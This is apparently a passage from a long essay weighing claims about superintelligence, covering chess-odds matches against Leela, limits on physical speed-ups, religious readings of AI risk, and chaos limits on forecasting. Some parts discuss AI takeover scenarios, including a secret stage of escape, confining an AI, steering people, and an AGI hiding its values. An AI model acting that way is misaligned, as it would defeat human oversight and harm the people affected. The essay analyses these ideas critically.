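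Yudkowsky also knows that Kasparov wants to win at chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, he and Soares write that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. But they argue in their book that nobody would know what that goal was. To conclude that people would be in danger, they also need Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal would seek power.

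### Chess without a queen

A new superintelligence might start with no army, no factories and no legal right to own anything. Chess is a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces.

titotal, the physicist who checked the falling-apple claim, tried this against Stockfish and described the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal would normally have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance. Against Stockfish without a rook, titotal won about 2 per cent of the time. That rose to about half when the engine lacked both bishops and 90 per cent when it lacked its queen. On this evidence, a weak player with enough extra material beats almost any amount of skill.

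But Stockfish picks its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it gives up most of its attacking chances when it is behind. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that trained against a model of strong human players and learned to exploit their mistakes. It easily beats players rated 1,600 despite starting without a queen.

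Other versions of Leela have played grandmasters and masters at various handicaps. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes two matches from 2024 and announces the match against Benjamin. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports the result of that match. Later results appear in *Man and machine* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) and in two more reports from the engine's developers, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

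| Date | Leela's handicap | Basic time for the human | Opponent | Points, Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 minutes | David Navara | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 minutes or longer | Awonder Liang | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | a knight | 60 minutes | Joel Benjamin | 3½–4½ |
| May 2025 | a knight | a few minutes | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| November 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
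| March 2026 | a queen for a knight | 3 minutes | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, Leela's developers trained a network specially for handicap games, and Leela's share of the points rose from 30 to 68 per cent. Nakamura was the world's second-ranked player when he lost 14–2. Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, and only Xiong came out ahead. In the rook games, nobody beat Leela without scoring at least 97 per cent for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

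Humans do much better against a chess engine when they have more time to think. The developers of Leela Chess Zero estimate that a player rated about 2400 would break even in a long game against Leela playing without a rook. In fast games with the same handicap, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against members of the world's top 50. The developers estimate that humans play about 600 points better in slow games than in fast ones. By the Elo formula, losing 600 points would cut a player's expected score from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. A machine that thinks much faster than people would keep them permanently short of time, at least where progress depends on the speed of thinking.

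Skill can therefore make up for a far larger shortage of resources than titotal's games suggested. LeelaQueenOdds relies partly on a crude form of prediction, since it has a statistical model of human mistakes but knows nothing about its particular opponent. But no player, however skilled, can win with a bare king, and nobody knows how large an advantage in resources humanity would start with.

People can also easily mistake resources for skill. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 LessWrong post, lists astonishing human feats as a hint of what a machine might do. One is that Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, which the post offers as a warning to anyone who hopes to confine an AI. Commenters replied that his brother had been running the empire and that associates had brought Guzmán suitcases of cash to bribe the staff.

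### Away from the board

Chess players see the whole board, and the rules never change. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in 2017 to beat Stockfish decisively after less than a day of playing against itself. Nobody can learn to fight a war this way, because a war can't be replayed a million times. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the only way to become good at real problems is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". There may also be tasks that even a superintelligence can't do very well. In *The Power of Intelligence*, AI Impacts suggests that predicting human brains may be one of them.

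Unknown rules can also favour the stronger side. People in a conflict could lose to a weapon they had not imagined, whereas a chess player never faces a new kind of piece. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs sometimes learn to control robots entirely in simulation. That works because engineers know the physics of a robot arm, but nobody can simulate a parliament equally well. An AI that worked for millions of customers at once would get plenty of practice with ordinary human affairs. It would get much less practice at coups and wars, though most of its opponents would also have little.

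A different objection is that a machine may be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Like Legg, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence by the goals a mind can achieve in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and they see no principled way to combine them into one score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that mixes superhuman insight with errors hardly any person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think people will probably remain better at some things as long as machines work so differently from people. If so, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, ahead of people in practically every field, may never arrive.

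This counts against an all-knowing machine much more than against a dangerous one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that bizarre failures don't disprove outstanding general intelligence, and they point out that people fall for optical illusions. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human, even though it has a blind spot for positions called fortresses. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces can hold out forever, but Stockfish may wrongly evaluate the position as winning for the other side.

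Sometimes the weaker side can exploit a blind spot. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a top program by slowly encircling its stones. Researchers had discovered the weakness by training a second program to beat it. They could run as many games as they liked against a program that didn't interfere with their testing, and people facing a hostile superintelligence might not have that chance.

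Physical work also takes time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has imagined "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* replies that robots would have to mine and transport materials for the factories, and those robots would also have to come from factories. Expanding one advanced industry means expanding all its suppliers, and people have to approve plans and move things.

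Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They describe a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish a project that is nine-tenths thinking only about ten times faster. They also reply that thinking can shorten the remaining tenth. A clever researcher can find the answer in old data, run many quick tests at once, or ask a laboratory for a single bacterium that makes all the drugs needed instead of ordering them one by one.

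Their historical examples vary in strength. The Human Genome Project finished two years early on a fifteen-year plan, and most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods. This shows how quickly methods can improve, but the total time saved was modest. They also say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data. They seem to count from 1911, when Einstein published an early estimate of how far the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by finishing the theory, more than three years before the 1919 eclipse confirmed the new figure. This supports their point, because he found the error before anyone had managed to measure the effect.

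Slow construction protects people only if they notice what is happening and can stop it, which is why Bostrom's scenario has a secret stage. The AI could also pay people to use factories that already exist. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI proposes making this argument less vague by choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long the work would take.

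### Giving up the strong view

The claims Yudkowsky relies on have changed more than his stated beliefs. In 2008 he illustrated the power of intelligence with three frames of a falling apple. In 2025 he and Soares wrote that the need for experimental data may limit how quickly an AI can act, though probably much less than people would guess. Their case for danger would hold even if the apple claim were false.

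Others have rejected the strong view. One LessWrong user read the site's older essays in 2017 and came to believe that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a video of a falling apple. By 2022, the same person thought this was close to nonsense and that intelligence is not a kind of magic. They believed each further gain in intelligence might bring a much smaller gain in real power.

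The argument for this view used the example of an insurance company. Suppose a policy pays out $1,000,000, and customers will pay at most $100,000 for it. An insurer that is 90 per cent sure a customer won't claim expects to break even. If it can find customers for whom it is justifiably 99 per cent sure, it expects to make $90,000 on each. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds a tenth as much as the one before, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds $9,000, and going to 99.99 per cent adds another $900.

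The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the example. Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent per step it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The second tenfold cut in the error rate therefore raises the plan's chance of success more than the first. The third adds much less, raising it to 99 per cent.

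## The reading of these beliefs as religion

For decades, outside observers have seen something religious in the idea of a superintelligence that works out almost everything, foresees what people will do and runs the world. The weaker idea, of a machine that only has to beat its opponents, doesn't look much like God. Scholars of religion use the word "religious" to describe a pattern in books and behaviour, while political critics use it as a warning.

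### Heaven in cyberspace

An apocalypse, in the original sense, is a text in which God reveals what is hidden. Ancient Jews and Christians wrote many, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) found the plot of these texts in popular books on robotics and called their version Apocalyptic AI. He drew mainly on *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by Ray Kurzweil. The table shows his comparison alongside the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he did not study.

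| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Brains learn slowly, forget and die | Companies are racing to build a machine they can't control |
| What ends it | God, soon | Evolution and faster computers, soon | A superintelligence with its own goals, perhaps soon |
| Can people stop it? | No, God has planned it | No, progress is inevitable | Yes, governments could |
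| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, then a universe that thinks | A world without people |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Machine bodies, later virtual ones | None |
| The dead | God raises the righteous | Computers simulate them back to life | No return |

The first two columns match closely. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying, and he expected minds to escape it by moving into machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that even the timetable is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction. In Moravec's future, robots first give people a life of ease, and a "Mind Fire" of computation sweeps across the universe only later.

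Kurzweil is open about the likeness to religion. He has called his work a spiritual quest and written of the need for a new religion. He also compared the Singularity to the sun, which people can't look at directly. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot noticed that in the eleventh century Saint Anselm had written much the same about the light in which God dwells.

Geraci goes further and argues that Jewish and Christian ideas caused these beliefs. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories brought in their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese robots became part of the existing world and shared in its holiness, and people did not need them to bring that world to an end. This is suggestive, but Japan and America differ in much besides religion, and the wish not to die is common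 enough to make uploading attractive to people with no Jewish or Christian background. The idea also varies among the people Geraci studies. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Yudkowsky's early views were close to Geraci's pattern, but his later views fit it less well. In 2000, when he still wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly, he wrote that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". He continued to think that an end might be near, but no longer saw it as inevitable or expected it to be happy.

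Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at Fribourg in Switzerland, thinks critics often treat two movements with separate histories as one. Transhumanism began in California in the 1960s among people who wanted to improve human beings, and it led to the Extropians and to an association that Bostrom helped found in 1998. Transhumanists try smart drugs and life-extending diets, and some arrange to have their bodies frozen after death. The other movement, which Krüger calls technological posthumanism, started in the mid-1980s with Moravec, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler. They expected machines to replace people, with human immortality as a by-product, and didn't mention the transhumanists until the early 2000s.

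The distinction matters because the most godlike claims come from the posthumanists. Tipler expected life to spread through the universe until it became omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient, and he identified the result with God. Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will wake up is similar. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More, by contrast, regard religion as an obstacle, and Bostrom has cited the religious overtones of "singularity" as a reason to avoid the word. This partly supports Gleiberman's suspicion that the movement chose its newer terms to escape an embarrassing past. Krüger adds that the two groups have since grown closer, so it is more understandable for critics to confuse them today.

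### Hope, despair and Pascal

In March 2016 Beth Singler, an anthropologist now at the University of Zurich, attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where about 60 people, mostly young men, discussed how to abolish suffering. One speaker wanted technology to adjust people's moods from birth, and told the young academics in the audience that writing journal articles wasn't enough. The group was also looking for a single rule from which all other ethical rules would follow. When Singler suggested that this sounded rather like looking for God, the members strongly denied it.

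Singler calls this existential hope. She studied existential despair through LessWrong, which she mostly observed by reading, and through the readers whom Roko's basilisk had frightened. She argues that anxiety underlies both moods. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained dirt as "matter out of place", and Singler suggests that people are similarly disturbed by "mind out of place", a mind where they did not expect one. This explains well why people on Twitter who watched a video of a leaping robot in 2018 wrote "Kill it now", but it is less convincing for people who have spent twenty years arguing about decision theory. The basilisk was also an unusual episode, and a conference of 60 people is a small sample of transhumanists.

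Singler also places the basilisk within implicit religion, a term that the Anglican priest Edward Bailey developed. The term applies only where members would reject the label. The community meets this condition, since 84 per cent of those who answered the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers held no religious views. Singler also describes the effective altruists' pledge to give away a tenth of their income as a secular tithe. But Bailey deliberately made the term broad enough to cover a devoted football supporter or a lifelong trade unionist, so calling something an implicit religion is a weaker claim than it may sound.

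The comparison with Pascal's wager, which The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* also draws, is more specific. Some LessWrong users drew it themselves, saying they had first met the basilisk in Sunday school. According to *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the interesting part is that religious themes have returned in a community that looks down on religion.

Roko's machine differs greatly from Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on anyone's bet, because it would exist partly as a result of people betting on it. A community that unanimously refused the wager would be safe. The rule that the machine punishes only people who have heard of it has a precedent in Christian theology. Thomas Aquinas held that unbelief is no sin in people who have never heard of the faith, and generations of sceptics have responded by questioning the purpose of sending missionaries.

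### A sacred machine

The economist Robin Hanson gives a psychological explanation in *AGI Is Sacred*. He argues that people idealise what they treat as sacred, setting it sharply apart from ordinary things and imagining it without decay, mess or internal conflict. Most ancient peoples had many gods with various abilities and faults. Jews and Christians, he says, had evidence of, at most, a long-lived, powerful and benevolent god, and turned him into one who was eternal, perfect and alone.

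Hanson thinks the same has happened to AI. The ordinary forecast is many specialised systems, which competing organisations build, patch and eventually throw away. The sacred version is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system at least as good as people at everything. He lists thirteen features that discussions of AI risk commonly give it. For example, its beliefs are all consistent and take account of all its information. It can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Its software never rots, though all large software today does. It can deceive everyone except other AGIs about its values. There is often only one AGI, stronger than the rest of the world combined.

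Those features include versions of the learning, prediction and oversight claims, so Hanson in effect attributes all three to one bias. That bias would also explain why people who accept one feature often go on to accept the rest without a separate argument.

But he lists assumptions without saying who makes them, and the people he has in mind have argued for some and abandoned others. One argument, which doesn't rely on reverence, is that a mind with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. This is a reason to expect a capable machine to become more consistent. He also lists the assumption that a machine has a separate "values" module that its designers can freeze, but Yudkowsky and Soares now deny that trained systems have one.

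Some predictions of Hanson's theory also fail. He says people avoid measuring sacred things, putting prices on them or reasoning about them explicitly. Rationalists assign probabilities to the end of the world and debate the exact figures, and effective altruists calculate what it costs to reduce the risk. According to *sacred values of future ais*, a LessWrong post, Hanson built his theory from 62 correlates of the things people hold sacred, such as democracy, medicine and love. Almost any strong commitment will match several of the 62, so a fair test would also have to count the ones it doesn't match.

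### Omniscience, providence and omnipotence

The learning claim only superficially resembles omniscience. Aquinas taught that God does not reason from one thing to another but knows everything at once, by knowing himself as its cause, and so has nothing to learn. Yudkowsky's machine starts out ignorant and has to learn from evidence, and even the ideal Solomonoff inductor gets some of its early predictions wrong. Someone who believes that a machine could hypothesize general relativity from three frames of a falling apple may overestimate the power of inference, but is not claiming that the machine has any information about the apple beyond those frames.

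The prediction claim more closely resembles providence, the doctrine that God foresees what happens and directs it to a good end. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every free person would do in every possible situation and uses that knowledge to decide which situations to create. With a computer in place of God, Molina's account fairly describes a superintelligence that models people in order to steer them. It also fits Omega, which has to know what the player would do before it fills the boxes.

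Even this comparison is inexact. Molina's God cannot be mistaken, while a machine could steer people usefully even if it often mispredicted their choices. Providence also includes care for people, but a machine that foresaw everyone's choices and used that knowledge to corner the copper market would still satisfy the prediction claim.

The Sysop resembles an omnipotent God, and Yudkowsky himself used the word omnipotence when he promised that it need not be meddlesome. But the Sysop would run on matter and energy it did not create, under physical laws it could not change, and would owe its existence and first goals to a team of programmers. In Christian doctrine, God is uncreated and made both matter and the physical laws. Bostrom's singleton resembles God even less, since a democratic world government could be one.

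The largest difference between these beliefs and classical theology concerns goodness. Classical theologians held that God's knowledge, power and goodness are inseparable, so a being that was all-knowing and all-powerful had to be good. Rationalists deny this, citing Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They worry that a superintelligence could pick up the wrong values during training, while most churches would reject a similar suspicion about God.

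### Seven movements and one acronym

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through space.) They make the broader charge that these movements share members, ancestors and aims, carry over racist and ableist attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build AGI. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Syed Mustafa Ali had already made the related complaint that Geraci's work ignored race and colonialism.

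Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost their faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". They say the movement promises immortality and a paradise without suffering in "the literal heavens". They see the singularity as its version of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up from Earth, and freezing the dead as its version of resurrection. Torres fears that people who expect paradise will excuse almost anything done to reach it.

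In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants that the seven movements have a common background. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free speech and equality before the law. A name for that shared background is useful, but the two parties still have different politics. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru also count as a TESCREAList, thinks it will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will lead to deaths. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

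Brennan also denies that the movements act like fanatics. Members debate Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify something terrible, but usually treat it as a paradox to escape. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means following an argument only until its conclusions become monstrous. Large EA funders divide their money between people alive now and people who may live later. Brennan admits that nobody can give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. This admission is serious because a movement that relies on its members' good sense to ignore some of its arguments will occasionally recruit someone who lacks it.

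Torres has the stronger case on the history, because many of the same people did move from one movement to the next. Surveys support Brennan's view of belief, since effective altruists disagree about longtermism, which would be odd if they shared a creed. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement.

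### No salvation for the faithful

Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to read as a promise of salvation. He predicts that the wrong kind of superintelligence would kill everyone, including his supporters, without judgment or malice. Christian apocalypses are often violent too, but in them someone judges what people deserve.

Torres answers that longtermists regard extinction as a tragedy mainly because it would prevent trillions of future lives, so the paradise remains what humanity would lose. On this view, Yudkowsky and the accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, hope for the same future but disagree about timing. Brennan half concedes this, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". The description fits some of them well, but not people who simply expect to be killed in their fifties and want to live. Most people in the field don't expect ruin, since the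 median AI safety leader in the 2026 survey thought it much less likely than not.

An article from Religion News Service points to a better parallel, which is that religious and AI doomsayers both make their predictions conditional. Some people will survive if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI human values. The philosopher Martin Buber used this kind of condition to distinguish prophecy from apocalypse. In an apocalypse the end is already settled, whereas a prophet warns people so that they will change course. Jonah, for example, warned Nineveh that it had forty days left, and God spared the city after it repented. By Buber's standard, Yudkowsky is a prophet.

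In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack. Andreessen blamed it on the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Torres considers Andreessen a member of the same faith.

### Technology as a creed

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, treats faith in AI as part of a larger faith in technology, which he calls the ideology of technological salvation. He argues that its believers reduce every problem to a technical one, make money by doing so, and hope to transcend every limit, including death. He repeatedly objects that exponential growth stops. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching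 the Earth after about 300 years, and the Sun's entire output after a little over 1,000. This argument is strong against billionaires who promise endless growth, but weaker against Yudkowsky, because an AI takeover would need only a few years of rapid progress, too short a time to reach those limits.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, argues in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) that technology as a whole has become the world's most powerful religion and needs a reformation. One of his examples is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship a godhead based on AI. Levandowski closed it around the end of 2020, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced its revival in 2023.

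In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from the book, Epstein calls Roko's basilisk a larger and more influential "belief community" than Levandowski's. The basilisk is certainly more famous, but "belief community" is an odd label for a community that mostly rejects the doctrine and whose founder banned it.

### Who gains from the story

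James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in whom the story helps than in where it came from. Rationalist writing on AI reminds him of medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from the machines that engineers were building. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, argues that company leaders took over this story because it made them indispensable. By that account, a machine god is coming whatever anyone does, so the public needs responsible people to build it first, and those people need enormous investment and little interference. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect warehouse workers whose movements are already controlled by algorithms.

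He allows that the rationalists clarified real questions about control, and that Bostrom organised scattered fears into a rigorous framework. He objects to what happened to the ideas in business and politics. The history partly supports this objection. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop companies that his own warnings seem to have helped create. According to Religion News Service, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

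But O'Sullivan's examples don't all support his argument. He says that fear of superintelligence favours light regulation, then complains that a 2023 American executive order placed its most forceful obligations on the developers of the largest models. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) He also recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and how Microsoft and the staff got him back within days. Two of the directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. In that case, the people closest to the superintelligence story tried to restrain the company and failed. This fits O'Sullivan's narrower claim that companies use the story when it suits them and drop it when it threatens their money.

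In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and America, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments don't show whether such warnings distract ministries and research funders.

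O'Sullivan adds that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) similarly calls AI a "millenarian project", like a group awaiting the second coming, because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future. The comparison overlooks that AI research, unlike waiting for the second coming, has produced a long series of partial successes, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026.

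### What the Pope says about AI

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He returned to the subject on 30 October in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, quotes the Pope's five main points with approval in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). The first is that the future of AI is "not pre-determined". People make the technology, so they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, when necessary, rejecting some of its uses. Leo cited his encyclical in support, and added that people who see only a race to be won risk forgetting those left behind.

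Moravec and Kurzweil, like the ancient apocalypses, present the future they describe as inevitable. Pope Leo, the head of the largest Christian church, rejects that view of AI. He also warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights, Agence France-Presse reported, because their human developers must answer for what they do. He said the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles for AI into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares also want international oversight, starting with a count of chips.

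## Whether people and societies can be predicted and steered

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a perfect predictor that did not have to be God. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past, for an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could do the calculations. Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon.

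In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that better instruments and faster computers would soon stop helping a machine with some tasks. If the world is as regular as Laplace thought, such improvements should keep bringing the machine closer to his demon. Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow. It still could not beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, because people already play that game perfectly. Other tasks are too hard for any mind to do well, and Heninger and Johnson think that much of forecasting is like this because of chaos.

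### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by ε₀, the error after a time t is roughly

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at the time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀).

The horizon T therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Suppose errors double every two days. About ten doublings cancel a thousandfold improvement in measurement, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the improvement extends the forecast by about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measuring a thousand times better again. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better.

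No instrument could be nearly that precise. Heninger and Johnson add that rounding errors, forces left out of the model and the random motion of atoms would spoil the forecast anyway, and that quantum mechanics makes perfectly precise measurement impossible.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. For the weather, Heninger and Johnson put the limit at about ten days, after which the historical average for the date is a better guide than a simulation. Averages often remain predictable when details do not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on 9 July next year, but July will be warmer than January. In some systems, though, the averages also drift chaotically and become unpredictable.

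### A limit that precision does not remove

Under the formula for T, anyone who can measure precisely enough can still forecast as far ahead as they like. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, argued that the atmosphere has a forecast limit that better measurement cannot remove. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

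Suppose that forecasters have perfect observations and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, and that the model is accurate for seven days. Inside each box it treats the air as uniform, which is its only source of error. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller scales. But if errors at those scales grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

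7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Infinitely small boxes would only double the original range. In Lorenz's words, the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer calls this limit the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property. The smallest scales may also matter less in practice than the argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales, and concluded that large-scale initial errors may often be what limits a forecast.

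AI weather models offer a new way to test the limit, because they run far faster than older models and let researchers trace a forecast's errors back to the starting conditions. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast model from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They adjusted the recorded starting conditions, by amounts typical of measurement error, until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases run with greater numerical precision, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit.

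The procedure works only with hindsight, because it needs the later weather to find the right starting state. The adjusted state may therefore contain information that no measurement could have provided at the time. It may also make up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its error was 21 per cent, on the fourth day. GraphCast's error for that day fell by 62 per cent.

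A follow-up study, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made the result even harder to interpret. Adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting states improved the forecasts by about as much. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both GraphCast and the starting states, but accepted a change to a starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 to 10 per cent. Some of the corrections to the starting states may therefore be genuine, though Pangu-Weather's improvement is weaker evidence of this because its forecasts were used to select the corrections.

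A further difficulty is that AI weather models seem to lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's argument implies. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The errors grew rapidly in a conventional model but not in Pangu-Weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the same growth in four newer AI models and did not find it. Their evidence is thin, because they used a single starting date and three of the models began with small-scale errors that were already about as large as they could get. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, provided a real test, and its small errors did not grow as they should have.

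*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast movements of the air. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, much as in a conventional model, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may be because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its ordinary mistakes accumulate.

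But the same thing happened in a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given every variable reproduced the butterfly effect and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow variables at long intervals. The more accurate networks learned only the average effect of the details, whereas Laplace's demon relies on knowing every detail. A superintelligence could presumably forecast the way these networks did. The experiments do not settle whether it could forecast the real weather a month ahead, because a model without the butterfly effect cannot show how much the effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

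### Predicting oneself and one another

Chaos prevents accurate prediction when the predictor's information is slightly incomplete. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found a limit on prediction that would hold even for a predictor with perfect data in a deterministic universe.

A machine asked to reply yes or no to the question "Will your reply be no?" will be wrong either way. More computing power does not help, and neither does telling the machine the correct reply in advance, since giving that reply makes it incorrect.

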